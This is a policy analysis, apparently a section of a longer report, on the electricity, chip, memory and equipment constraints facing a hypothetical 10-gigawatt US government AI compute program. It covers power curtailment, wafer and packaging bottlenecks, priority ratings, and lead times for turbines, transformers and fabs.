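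The number of hours a year the program would be short of power depends on where its sites are. At a 0.5% curtailment rate, Norris and colleagues found room for about 18 gigawatts of new demand in PJM, 15 in MISO's Midwestern region, and 10 each in Texas and in SPP, the operator for the central plains. A 2.5-gigawatt site in each region would use only a small part of that room, so each would probably face fewer than 85 hours of cuts a year, as long as other new data centers did not take the same capacity and the local lines were strong enough.

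If the program put all 10 gigawatts in Texas, it would use all the room for new demand there and might face power cuts during about 180 hours. It would also need an exception to the pause on connecting new data center projects to the Texas grid, which the EIA referred to in September 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star. At any site, weak local lines like those in the city example could cause thousands of hours of shortages.

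### Who would lose power in a heat wave

At a 0.5% curtailment rate, the program would give up 438 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what 37,500 homes use. If it kept running, other customers would have to give up that amount. The annual total is small, but in the worst hour the shortage could approach the full 10 gigawatts. If an air-conditioned home uses 3 kilowatts on a hot evening, utilities would have to cut off more than 3 million homes to save 10 gigawatts.

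A president would find it very hard to defend causing blackouts on a hot evening to keep a data center running. Utilities would carry out the cuts under state rules, so governors and state regulators would share the blame and could resist. The policy on backup generators instead treats data centers as a source of help for homes. A program that agreed to pause, or to run its own generators, would avoid most of this conflict.

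The state would still face a dispute over who pays. The EIA expects the average household price of electricity to rise from 17.2 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2025 to 18.2 cents in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027. Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's order to PJM did not settle who pays for grid upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Energy Department wants data centers connected quickly, but it has also pressed PJM to track delayed and canceled projects so that the customers responsible pay for new generation (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

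The dispute over the cost of keeping old plants open is mostly about fairness. Supplying 10 gigawatts would take between six and seven plants the size of Campbell. At Campbell's rate of spending, they would cost about $1.9 billion over 18 months, or 0.03 cents for each kilowatt-hour sold in the country. Almost nobody would notice that on a bill, but if the customers of a few utilities had to pay it all, their regulators would have good reason to fight the program. Washington could remove that objection by paying the $1.9 billion itself, which is less than 1% of one year's budget in Berg and Ho's plan.

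Money would not remove the states' authority over power plants and local electric service, however. A Chinese program would face fewer such vetoes and have more spare electricity. An American president would need the cooperation of several governors, and could get it more easily by choosing sites with strong power lines and promising to shut the sites down during heat waves.

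## How many chips could be taken from other users

The four-site program in the electricity example would need about 15 million H100 equivalents to use its 10 gigawatts. It would take most of these chips from other AI companies, whether it claimed data centers already in operation or new deliveries.

### Who holds the installed chips

According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, five companies own 71% of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Google holds around 25%, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold about 46%. The remaining 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese companies, governments and developers that buy their own chips.

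These shares do not show who would lose computing time. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. An order to Microsoft to hand over a third of its accelerators might therefore hurt OpenAI most, and the same order to Google might hurt Anthropic and Google's own researchers.

A government could avoid some of this by dealing directly with the tenant. If OpenAI joined the program, it would bring its rental contracts, and the cloud companies would only have to keep honoring them. OpenAI's own users would then lose out. This is simpler than taking machines from thousands of tenants, but it works only with developers that agree to join.

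Some finished chips may also be in storage. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers once Washington allowed the sales. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stock equaled about 700,000 H100s, more than SpaceXAI was using. A government could have redirected these chips without taking any from working data centers.

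### What a takeover would involve

Suppose a cloud company has 100 accelerators, customers are using 95 of them, and the government claims 30. Five come from the idle accelerators and 25 from customers, who lose 26% of what they were using. The company can shut off a customer's accelerators in minutes, but the customer needs time to copy its data and find replacements, and in a shortage there may be none to rent.

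The program would also need the people who run the machines. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per chip, a run on a million accelerators would be interrupted about every three minutes. The engineers who know a cluster's faults work for its owner, and a takeover that drove them away could lose more computing time than it gained.

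Software is another obstacle. Most AI programs run on Nvidia's GPUs through Nvidia's software, CUDA, but around three quarters of Google's compute consists of TPUs. Those TPUs make up about 19% of the world's AI compute, and a crash program whose code ran only on GPUs could not use them. Anthropic trains on GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a skilled developer can use several kinds, but writing and tuning the software takes a long time.

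Different types of chips also work poorly together on one task. Suppose a training run gives equal work to an H100 and to a newer chip that is 2.5 times as fast. The newer chip finishes early and waits, so the pair does the work of 2 H100s rather than 3.5. Engineers can divide the work unevenly, but this gets harder as the number of chip types grows. Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents from peak arithmetic speed alone, so they don't account for this problem. The mismatch is another reason to run separate experiments on a pool of chips assembled from many owners.

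A training run spread over several sites also depends on the links between them, because the sites have to exchange updates to the model after each training step. For a model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at two bytes each, that could mean sending 4 terabytes, which would take 32 seconds over a link that carries one terabit a second. If the step itself took 30 seconds, the run would go at about half speed. A link ten times as fast would cut the wait to about 3 seconds. A single pair of long-distance optical fibers can carry 20 terabits a second or more, so the government could probably solve this problem by buying more capacity wherever fiber already runs near the sites.

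### What the factories make now

TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $33.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Its newest process generation, 2 nanometers, brought in 8% of wafer sales, 3 nanometers 33% and 5 nanometers 28%, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call.

TSMC does not publish wafer counts, but Epoch AI estimates them by dividing wafer revenue by price, about $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer and $17,500 for a 5-nanometer one. This method gives about 650,000 wafers at 3 nanometers for the third quarter. Prices have probably risen since 2025, so the table uses 600,000. The packaging figure for 2026 is three times the monthly capacity of 130,000 wafers forecast for the end of the year in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

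| Input | Output per quarter, late 2025 | Output per quarter, late 2026 | Share used by the four largest AI chip designers, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer wafers from TSMC | 400,000 | About 600,000 | About 10% of both kinds together (all of 2025) |
| 5-nanometer wafers from TSMC | 576,000 | About 600,000 | As above |
| Advanced packaging wafers | About 200,000 | About 390,000 | 84% |
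| High-bandwidth memory | $11.2 billion | Sold out | 97% |

The evidence conflicts on which input now limits accelerator production. In January, TSMC's managers said the company's wafer supply, not electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported shortages of packaging and of both of the newest kinds of wafer.

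TSMC talks most about shortages in its own factories, but *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the newsletter techsoda, covers the whole supply chain. It projects that the gap between demand and supply in packaging will shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, and finds that memory has become the tighter limit. Memory is the most likely limit, since AI chips were already using almost all of it a year ago. But a program that solved the memory problem would soon run into shortages of packaging and then of 3-nanometer wafers.

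Wafers have become harder to get since 2025, when AI designers could get more by outbidding phone makers, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI designers together. Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators also use 3 nanometers. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a newsletter article by upcurious, estimates that each gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 of these wafers. If a gigawatt of Nvidia hardware costs around $35 billion, Nvidia's recent quarterly sales to data centers come to about 3 gigawatts. Once all of those chips are Rubins, Nvidia will need about 170,000 wafers a quarter, over 25% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output.

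### Why a car-chip factory cannot make accelerators

A process generation is a set of machines and recipes for making circuits of a certain fineness. Labels such as "3 nanometers" once described the size of a part, but they are now little more than names, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Most of the chips in a car use processes of 40 nanometers or older. A factory that makes them lacks the ASML machines that print the finest circuits and hundreds of other steps that accelerators require, so it could not make accelerators even if the state ordered it to.

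TSMC makes Apple's newest phone processors with the same processes it uses for AI chips, so it could switch a production line from Apple's wafers to Nvidia's. Nvidia would already have the masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, for any chip in production. The first extra AI chips would be ready about four months after the switch.

TSMC can also move equipment between neighboring chip generations. It is converting 5-nanometer tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometer wafers, and it shifts some work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. But many accelerators still use the 5-nanometer family, so each conversion raises the supply of some AI chips by reducing the supply of others.

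Moving a chip to a different process or company takes far longer, because engineers have to redesign it for the new factory's rules, make new masks and test samples. Wei told analysts that it takes about five years to get from first tests with a chipmaker to volume production. But he has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, and a rushed redesign for a process that already works might take one to two years, which is still too slow for a program that wants its chips within a year.

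In 2021, the car industry learned how slow these factories are. Carmakers had cut their chip orders in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed showrooms, and chip factories sold the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Car sales recovered within months, but the capacity was already taken. The American, German and Japanese governments asked Taiwan for help in early 2021, and TSMC raised its output of microcontrollers, the small chips that run things like brakes and windows, by about 60% that year. Even so, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cut carmakers' 2021 output by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion.

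TSMC already had the right processes, a willing customer and pressure from three governments, but still needed months to get more chips to car factories. The shortage also showed that a missing cheap part can halt production of an expensive product. A crash AI program that crowded out simple chips could delay its own servers, which need power-management chips made on older processes. In July 2026, these were one of the few kinds of older chip for which TSMC reported strong demand.

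### The memory shortage of 2026

High-bandwidth memory is made by the same basic process as the ordinary memory (DRAM) in phones and computers, but it needs roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, according to upcurious. A factory that moves wafers from phone memory to AI memory therefore loses about three gigabytes of phone memory for every gigabyte of AI memory it adds. The ratio is heading toward four with the newest generation.

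The newsletter forecasts that AI will use 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026. Contract prices for ordinary memory have risen by 40 to 70%. The three memory makers moved production to the customers who paid most, without any government ordering it, and everyone else bid for what was left.

Makers of cheaper consumer goods suffered most. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to free supply for larger customers. TSMC reported in July and again in October that rising component prices were hurting its consumer and price-sensitive markets. Its revenue from digital consumer electronics fell 12% in the third quarter, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 22%.

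Expensive products have been affected less. TSMC's managers expected in January that buyers of high-end phones and computers would care less about memory prices, and its smartphone revenue rose by 10% in the third quarter, when companies usually launch new phones. TSMC also blamed the general economy for weak consumer demand, so memory prices are not the only cause.

The shortage has spread to companies that use neither memory nor advanced processes. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that older factories and packaging companies are raising prices, and that some chip designers have customer orders but no factory to fill them. TSMC described demand for most older chips as weak in the same month, so the shortage probably affects some products and suppliers more than others.

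A crash program would worsen these effects, but a government could at least choose which users lose out, whereas the market has favored those who could pay. The government could protect the supply of memory for medical equipment and weapons and let the price of game consoles rise.

### One quarter's output

The following example uses Nvidia's B300, an accelerator with two large logic dies and 288 gigabytes of memory, and the world's supply of inputs in the last quarter of 2025. It follows Epoch AI's method of dividing the supply of each input by the amount needed for one finished accelerator, allowing for parts that fail.

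- **Logic.** Suppose a wafer holds 60 dies and 70% of them work. That is enough for 21 accelerators, and about 20 remain after 5% fail in packaging.
- **Packaging.** If 15 accelerators fit on a packaging wafer, about 14 survive.
- **Memory.** At $13 a gigabyte, an accelerator needs about $3,700 of memory, or $3,900 after the same losses.

These are round numbers, and the real ones may differ by a fifth or more.

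| Input | World supply in the quarter | Accelerators from 10% of it | Accelerators from everything the four AI designers did not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometer wafers | 640,000 | 1,280,000 | Over 10 million |
| Packaging wafers | 200,000 | 280,000 | 450,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | $11.2 billion | 287,000 | 86,000 |

An accelerator needs all three inputs, so the smallest number in each column is the number of accelerators that could be made. A government that took 10% of each input would get about 280,000 B300s, or roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents. Most of its wafers would be left over, because 2.2% of the wafers would be enough to make that many accelerators.

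Almost all of those 280,000 would have gone to other AI customers anyway. By taking the whole supply from everyone else, such as phone makers and smaller chip designers, the world could have made 86,000 more accelerators, an increase of 3% (last column). Halting all phone processor production on the 5-nanometer lines would not have added any accelerators, because there was no memory for them.

Ordinary memory is a much bigger source. If AI uses 20% of the world's DRAM wafers, taking another 5% of the world's wafers would give it a quarter more memory and leave other buyers with about 6% less. That might allow a quarter more accelerators, but packaging is already about 10% short, so a program would have to expand packaging at the same time. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment for packaging lines takes at least seven to nine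 months to arrive. Memory makers also need special machines to drill and stack the chips, and upcurious finds that they have almost no factory space left for new tools.

A program starting in December 2026 would realistically have to take accelerators that other AI companies have ordered. At the growth rate of the past two years, the world will add about 12 million H100 equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, 16 million in the second and 20 million in the third. A program that took 30% of each quarter's output would have close to 15 million by the end of September, enough for its 10 gigawatts. Every other buyer would get 30% less than expected, but because output is growing by about a quarter every three months, their deliveries would return to late 2026 levels in about four or five months. They would also keep all the machines they already own, so they would lose only growth.

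The estimate depends on output continuing to grow while memory is in short supply. If output stayed at 10 million a quarter, the same 30% share would take five quarters to reach 15 million.

### Taiwan, South Korea and American fabs

TSMC does nearly all its advanced packaging in Taiwan. Some wafers from its Arizona plant still go there to be made into finished accelerators, according to AsiaAI.FYI. If a war or blockade cut off the island, the supply of new accelerators would stop within about a quarter, once chips in transit had arrived.

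American fabs could make many of the logic dies. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer wafers, part of the 5-nanometer family that the B300 uses. If it makes 20,000 wafers a month, a quarter's output of 60,000 would be enough for 1.2 million accelerators, over 40% of what the world's memory supply could have supported in late 2025. TSMC expects a second Arizona fab, for 3-nanometer chips, to start production in the third quarter of 2027.

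The United States is much weaker in the later steps, packaging the chips and supplying their memory. Intel has its own advanced packaging, which Wei welcomed as a way to relieve TSMC, but chip designers would have to adapt their products to it. Micron is American but makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. Without memory from Asia, dies made in Arizona would pile up in storage. Accelerators can use ordinary graphics memory instead, as cheaper GPUs do, but it supplies data several times more slowly, and most of it also comes from Asia.

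Inventories would help for a short time. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, about $1.4 billion of this was high-bandwidth memory, enough for roughly 360,000 B300s. Part of it was probably in Taiwan, waiting for packaging.

South Korea matters as much as Taiwan to the supply of AI chips. During a crisis over Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung could keep making memory, but they would have few places to send it for packaging. If they stopped making it, TSMC would have logic dies and packaging lines but no memory to attach. The US government would need the Korean government's cooperation, and Korea has its own AI companies that want these chips.

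### Buying instead of ordering

A rich government might not need to force anyone to give up chips. Berg and Ho's program would have about $49 billion a quarter for hardware, and Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-center products in its latest quarter. At current prices, the program could therefore pay for about 45% of those products.

The program would get fewer than that by bidding. If supply is fixed and the other buyers keep spending $107.6 billion, prices rise by about 45% and the program's $49 billion buys 31% of the chips. With a priority rating, the program would pay the old price and get 45%, which is almost 50% more chips for the same money. The real difference would be smaller because some buyers would drop out as prices rose, but the extra spending would go to Nvidia and its suppliers as profit.

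At any given moment, much of the chip supply isn't for sale. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers and customers total $540 billion (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), and its customers have planned buildings around their deliveries. The government could pay some of them to give up their place in the queue. A company whose data center was running late might gladly accept, but one whose building was ready would want to be paid the profit it expected from the chips.

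TSMC doesn't sell to the highest bidder either. Wei told analysts that a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase would drive customers out of business, and that the company allocates wafers through discussions with customers. It also checks the construction and power supply of American data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage. A finished data center would therefore help a government program get wafers more than an offer to pay a high price would.

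TSMC's customers exaggerate their requests, as aircraft offices did to the War Production Board in 1943. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, joked that every customer gives him an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC has learned over decades to discount these requests, which is a reason for a state to let the company divide up its wafers and influence the division from outside.

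Money is the better tool for getting memory chips, whose makers have let prices rise steeply. Wei spoke enviously of a memory company's 86% gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. A state could offer more, or pay for production lines in advance, as large customers have offered to do. But memory is sold out, so over the next year a higher bid would mostly change who gets it.

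Companies may also cooperate to avoid being forced. In September 2021, during the car-chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for confidential data on stocks and orders. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned that she could compel answers. More than 150 replied, including TSMC and Samsung, and by January 2022 the department reported that buyers' typical stock of scarce chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to under five. The process took four months, far less time than the department's industry surveys usually take.

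However, a company loses little by sharing data and a lot by giving up accelerators. The five large owners would have reason to agree to a national program if it paid them and included their own AI work. The customers who rent their accelerators would not be part of the negotiations, and neither would the phone and computer makers whose memory the program might take next.

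## How fast new power supply and new chip factories can be built

A program that diverted 15 million H100 equivalents would need new buildings and new sources of electricity to run them, unless it took over other companies' data centers. To get more chips than the world already makes, it would also need new factories.

Part of the lead time for new power supply and chip factories is spent waiting while suppliers work through earlier orders. The rest goes to design, manufacture, permits, construction and learning to run the finished plant. A priority rating can remove most of the wait for earlier orders but does little to speed up the other steps.

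### Gas turbines

New American power plants that have to run day and night usually burn gas, and only three companies make large gas turbines for the world market. The American one is GE Vernova. Its orders and reservations grew from 100 to 116 gigawatts in three months, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci 2026). In December 2025 the company told investors it would be making 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by the third quarter of 2026 (GE Vernova 2025). At that rate, 116 gigawatts would take 5.8 years. By July the company was taking reservations for 2031, which fits this estimate if output keeps rising.

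Some buyers in the queue for large turbines are not ready to build. About half of the gigawatts under contract at the end of 2025 were reservations, which hold a production slot without a firm order. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it agreed to sell Microsoft their electricity (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*). A government could pay buyers who still lack a site or a customer to give up their slots. This would delay fewer power plants than a priority rating, which pushes back everyone in the queue.

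The government could also get turbines ahead of foreign buyers, since GE Vernova has customers in 26 countries. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Defense Production Act can make manufacturers serve domestic customers before exports. Allied governments that lost turbines would object, and some of them control supplies of memory and chipmaking machines that the program would need.

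Making more turbines takes longer. GE Vernova has added hundreds of workers and machines, according to Utility Dive, and in September its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said it was speeding up its capacity additions by 50% this year (Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*, 2026). Turbine makers have been cautious since the early 2000s, when an American gas boom ended and many of their orders disappeared. The administration has been pressing for more output (Bloomberg's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines*, 2026). A federal promise to buy turbines for ten years would probably help more than pressure, because it would reduce the company's risk from another bust.

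Large turbines are standard models, so officials could cut the wait for one from more than four years to a few months by taking a turbine that a factory had nearly finished for another customer. Building the rest of the power plant would still take years. In a 2025 podcast, *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure*, Frazier, Fist and colleagues discussed minimum construction times of about three years for new gas power, four for advanced geothermal and six for small nuclear reactors. A gas plant approved in December 2026 would therefore start running around the end of 2029 at the earliest, even if its turbine were ready.

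### Transformers and circuit breakers

Power plants and data centers also need transformers, and circuit breakers that cut off the current when something fails. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a study by an energy consultancy, gives average American lead times for the second quarter of 2025:

| Equipment | Lead time | Excess of demand over supply in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid | 143 weeks | 100% |
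| Other large power transformers | 128 weeks | 39% |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which supply large buildings | 46 weeks | 13% |
| Switchgear, which houses breakers and switches | 44 weeks | 15% to 36%, depending on voltage |

The wait for three-phase pad-mounted transformers had been 30 weeks only three months earlier. Demand for high-voltage breakers exceeded supply by 20%, and buyers have sometimes waited about three years for the largest ones.

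Waits do not seem to have shortened much since. Global Data Center Hub gave almost the same averages in August 2026, but it used a Wood Mackenzie survey and may have been repeating the older figures. Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, told S&P Global that customers were waiting up to 40 months (*No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand*, 2026). *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), written by a company president, cites a PwC estimate of up to four years for the highest-capacity units.

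Transformer lead times from before the shortage give a rough estimate of how much of the current wait is queueing rather than work. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) reports that lead times have quadrupled to as much as two years, which implies they were about six months before 2022. The largest units took longer, perhaps a year. If design, manufacture and testing still take 6 to 12 months, 60% to 80% of a 128-week wait is queueing.

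A rated order could therefore save a lot of time on transformers. But makers design most large transformers for one location, so a unit nearly finished for a utility in Ohio may have the wrong voltage for a site in Texas. Officials could divert turbines and breakers more easily.

To forecast how bad the shortage will get, Yao and Dvorkin estimated how much equipment the country will need for new power plants, data centers and electric cars, and to replace what wears out. They converted this into tons of copper, steel and other metals and compared that with the amount of metal that usually goes into such equipment. In their high-growth case, the country falls 28.5% short of the equipment it needs in 2030. In their baseline case, the shortage starts in 2027, when data centers get only about half of the transformers they need.

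Copper runs out first in this model, but a government could reallocate it fairly easily. The model allocates only about 9,000 tons a year to all American grid equipment, while the country uses more than 1.5 million. Data center transformers need about 280 tons of copper per gigawatt, so a 10-gigawatt program would need about 2,800 tons. The limit is probably factories and skilled workers. Wood Mackenzie reports that manufacturers are short of technicians and of copper wire made to the right specification, not copper in general. The model also finds no shortage in 2025 or 2026, although buyers were already waiting more than two years for delivery.

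The energy research group RMI expects shortages of grid equipment to last until at least 2030 (*Solving the Gridlock*). Wood Mackenzie, however, expects the shortfall in generator step-up transformers to shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, partly because lower federal support will mean fewer solar and wind farms. New American limits on foreign grid equipment could worsen the shortages. They could disrupt more than $22 billion of the imports recorded since 2025 (Kizhakedath 2026, *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market*). A president who wanted a crash program could start by granting exceptions to those limits.

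### Moving one buyer forward

Suppose a factory starts 4 large transformers a month and has 80 on order. A new customer waits 20 months for a production slot and another 8 while the factory makes the transformer. The program orders 20 transformers with a priority rating.

| | Without a rating | With a rating |
|---|---|---|
| The program's 20 transformers enter production | Months 20 to 25 | Months 0 to 5 |
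| The other 80 enter production | Months 0 to 20 | Months 5 to 25 |
| The program's last transformer arrives | Month 33 | Month 13 |

The program gets each of its 20 transformers 20 months sooner, which saves 400 months in total. The other customers get each of their 80 transformers 5 months later, which adds 400 months, so the rating does not shorten the total wait.

Some of those other customers may be building power plants that the program needs. If ten of the 80 transformers were for a gas plant near the program's data center, the plant could open 5 months late and miss a summer. The data center would then face more curtailment, or the region would have less power for everyone. Officials could rate the plant's orders too, but they would then have to rate its breakers and grid connection upgrades, and ratings would spread again, as they did in 1941.

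Dvorkin said something similar already happens without ratings. Utilities have to outbid data center developers who can pay extra for speed, and power plants need transformers from the same factories (Trapnell (2026), *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Yao and Dvorkin's model assumes a more sensible order, in which scarce materials go first to grid transformers, then to power plant equipment, and only then to equipment for data centers and other users. An AI agency running a crash program would be tempted to reverse that order.

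Ten gigawatts of turbines would take six months of GE Vernova's output, so each of its other customers would wait about six months longer. About 80% of its contracted gigawatts are for traditional customers such as utilities, and 20% are for data centers. Most of the delayed turbines would therefore be for power plants meant to serve the public.

### Waiting for a grid connection

A new power plant has to go through interconnection, the process for joining the grid, before it can sell electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical project that opened in 2023 had requested its connection almost five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects that opened in 2008. Most projects that apply never get built. When one drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it in the queue.

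In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia's data centers, warned that the biggest new sites could wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

A priority rating cannot shorten the grid connection queue, because the developer is not buying a product. Grid operators can reorder the queue with FERC's approval, as PJM did in 2025 when it picked 51 power projects, totaling 11.8 gigawatts, to study ahead of others. PJM expected most of them to be running by 2030 and the rest by 2031. Even these projects would take around five years, because they still needed permits, turbines, transformers and construction crews.

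### What xAI skipped in Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, mainly by avoiding the slow steps. It moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory instead of constructing a building. The local grid could supply only a small part of the roughly 140 megawatts it needed, so xAI rented gas turbines on trailers and put them beside the building. It also installed Tesla batteries to smooth out sudden jumps in demand during training runs.

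xAI ran the turbines without an air pollution permit, arguing that the rules exempted temporary equipment. Residents and environmental groups disputed this, and opponents counted as many as 35 turbines at the site. The county issued a permit for 15 in July 2025. TVA approved a 150-megawatt grid supply in November 2024, and it became available the following spring. Getting ordinary grid power therefore took almost a year, even for a customer in a great hurry.

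xAI again used an existing building and nearby gas turbines for the larger Colossus 2, which shows that the method can work at almost a gigawatt. The company bought the warehouse in March 2025, and by September 2026 the site had 946 megawatts for computing equipment. This took about 18 months, less than the two years that Epoch AI estimated for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

Small turbines use more fuel than large plants, but for an AI company the extra expense is small compared with the cost of its chips. A small turbine turns about a third of the energy in gas into electricity, while a large modern plant that also captures the exhaust heat turns over half. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about 4 cents a kilowatt-hour in the small turbine and 2.6 cents in the large plant. A one-gigawatt site would therefore pay about $123 million more a year for fuel.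 Its chips would cost $35 billion, or about $24 million a day over the four-year life that Fist assumes. If small turbines let the site open six days earlier, the savings on idle chips would cover a year of extra fuel.

A crash program could therefore afford almost any price for quick power, but there may not be enough small turbines. A common trailer-mounted model produces about 16 megawatts, so one of the four 2.5-gigawatt sites would need 156 of them running, plus spares, and the whole 10-gigawatt program would need over 600. Other data center operators want them too. GE Vernova (2026) expects up to $500 million a year in extra orders from fitting its jet-engine-based turbines with matching electrical and control equipment. Rated orders would get the program more of these turbines, but some hospitals, oil fields and rival AI companies would go without.

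Batteries are quicker still, because factories make them in identical units. In 2017 Tesla completed a 100-megawatt battery in South Australia about two months after the final contract. Batteries don't generate electricity, but they could power a data center through the evening peak. Running a 2.5-gigawatt site for four hours would take 10 gigawatt-hours of storage. At about $250 a kilowatt-hour, this would cost $2.5 billion, or 3% of the price of the site's chips. Much of the world's battery supply comes from China, which would be a problem for a program meant to beat China.

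According to Global Data Center Hub, a data center building normally takes about two years to construct, which is less than the average wait for a large transformer. A developer who orders the transformer when construction starts will therefore have an empty building for several months. The Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* describes two new data centers in Silicon Valley that can't open because they lack electrical equipment. Finishing buildings like these may be the program's best use of priority powers.

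Labor would also slow the program. If Abilene needs a few thousand workers, ten sites of that size would need perhaps 30,000 to 40,000, including many electricians. Officials could not reassign workers as the War Production Board reassigned machinists in 1944, so the program would have to attract them with higher pay, mostly from other data centers and power plants.

### Four chip factories

New fabs take longer than new data centers. The table traces three American projects and a Japanese one.

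| Factory | Announced | Construction began | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | Spring 2021 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | Late 2021 | April 2022 | December 2024 |
| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | September 2022 | First planned for 2025, then for 2030 or 2031 |
| Micron, New York | October 2022 | January 2026 | Planned for around 2030 |

TSMC's Arizona chip factory took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and about three and a half from the start of construction. In July 2023 the company postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the specialized equipment. It brought in hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan, over the objections of local unions, and finished only slightly behind its original schedule.

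TSMC's C.C. Wei has complained more about permits. In January 2025 he told an audience in Taiwan that the company had to spend $35 million writing about 18,000 rules for the project because local regulators had none for such a factory. The second Arizona fab has not been much faster. TSMC announced the fab's 3-nanometer process in December 2022 and expects production in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years later.

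The Kumamoto fab, a fair example of a fast project, took 32 months from the start of construction to volume production, even with crews working around the clock and the Japanese government paying a large part of the cost. It makes older, simpler chips than the Arizona fabs do. CSET found in 2021 that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. Those averages include many simpler factories, so two years is probably too optimistic for an advanced one.

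Intel delayed its first Ohio fab for a different reason. The company was losing money and did not have enough customers for the chips, so in February 2025 it moved the opening to 2030 or 2031. A government could have prevented most of this delay by promising to buy the output. Samsung had a similar problem at its fab in Taylor, Texas, until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025. A half-finished fab with no customers is a good target for a crash program because the building already exists and money can restart the work.

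Construction of Micron's New York project took more than three years to begin, largely because of environmental reviews and site preparation. This delay matters more to a crash program than Intel's because memory is the input most likely to limit accelerator production. Expanding an existing campus is much quicker. SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to build a new memory fab in Cheongju, South Korea, and had a cleanroom, the dust-free space for the machines, ready about 18 months later. The company already had the land, the power supply and trained staff nearby.

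### Machines and trained staff

A new fab cannot make chips until its machines are installed, and those machines account for most of the cost of an advanced fab. In 2025, ASML sold 48 of its machines for printing the finest circuits. A 3-nanometer wafer passes through such a machine about 20 times. If one machine handles around 80,000 passes a month, a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month needs five, or about a tenth of ASML's 2025 sales. A single American fab is unlikely to exhaust the supply. But ASML's customers order a year or more ahead, and American priority ratings do not bind the company.

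Washington has some influence over ASML because the company makes the light sources for its lithography machines in San Diego. It could delay those light sources, but that would reduce the number of machines for everyone. Negotiating a place in ASML's queue, perhaps by buying one from Intel or TSMC, would work better.

American ratings would bind Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three American companies that make many of the other machines in a fab. But each rated machine would be taken from another customer's order, most likely one for Micron's new fab in Idaho or TSMC's in Arizona. The program could therefore delay its own future chips to equip another factory.

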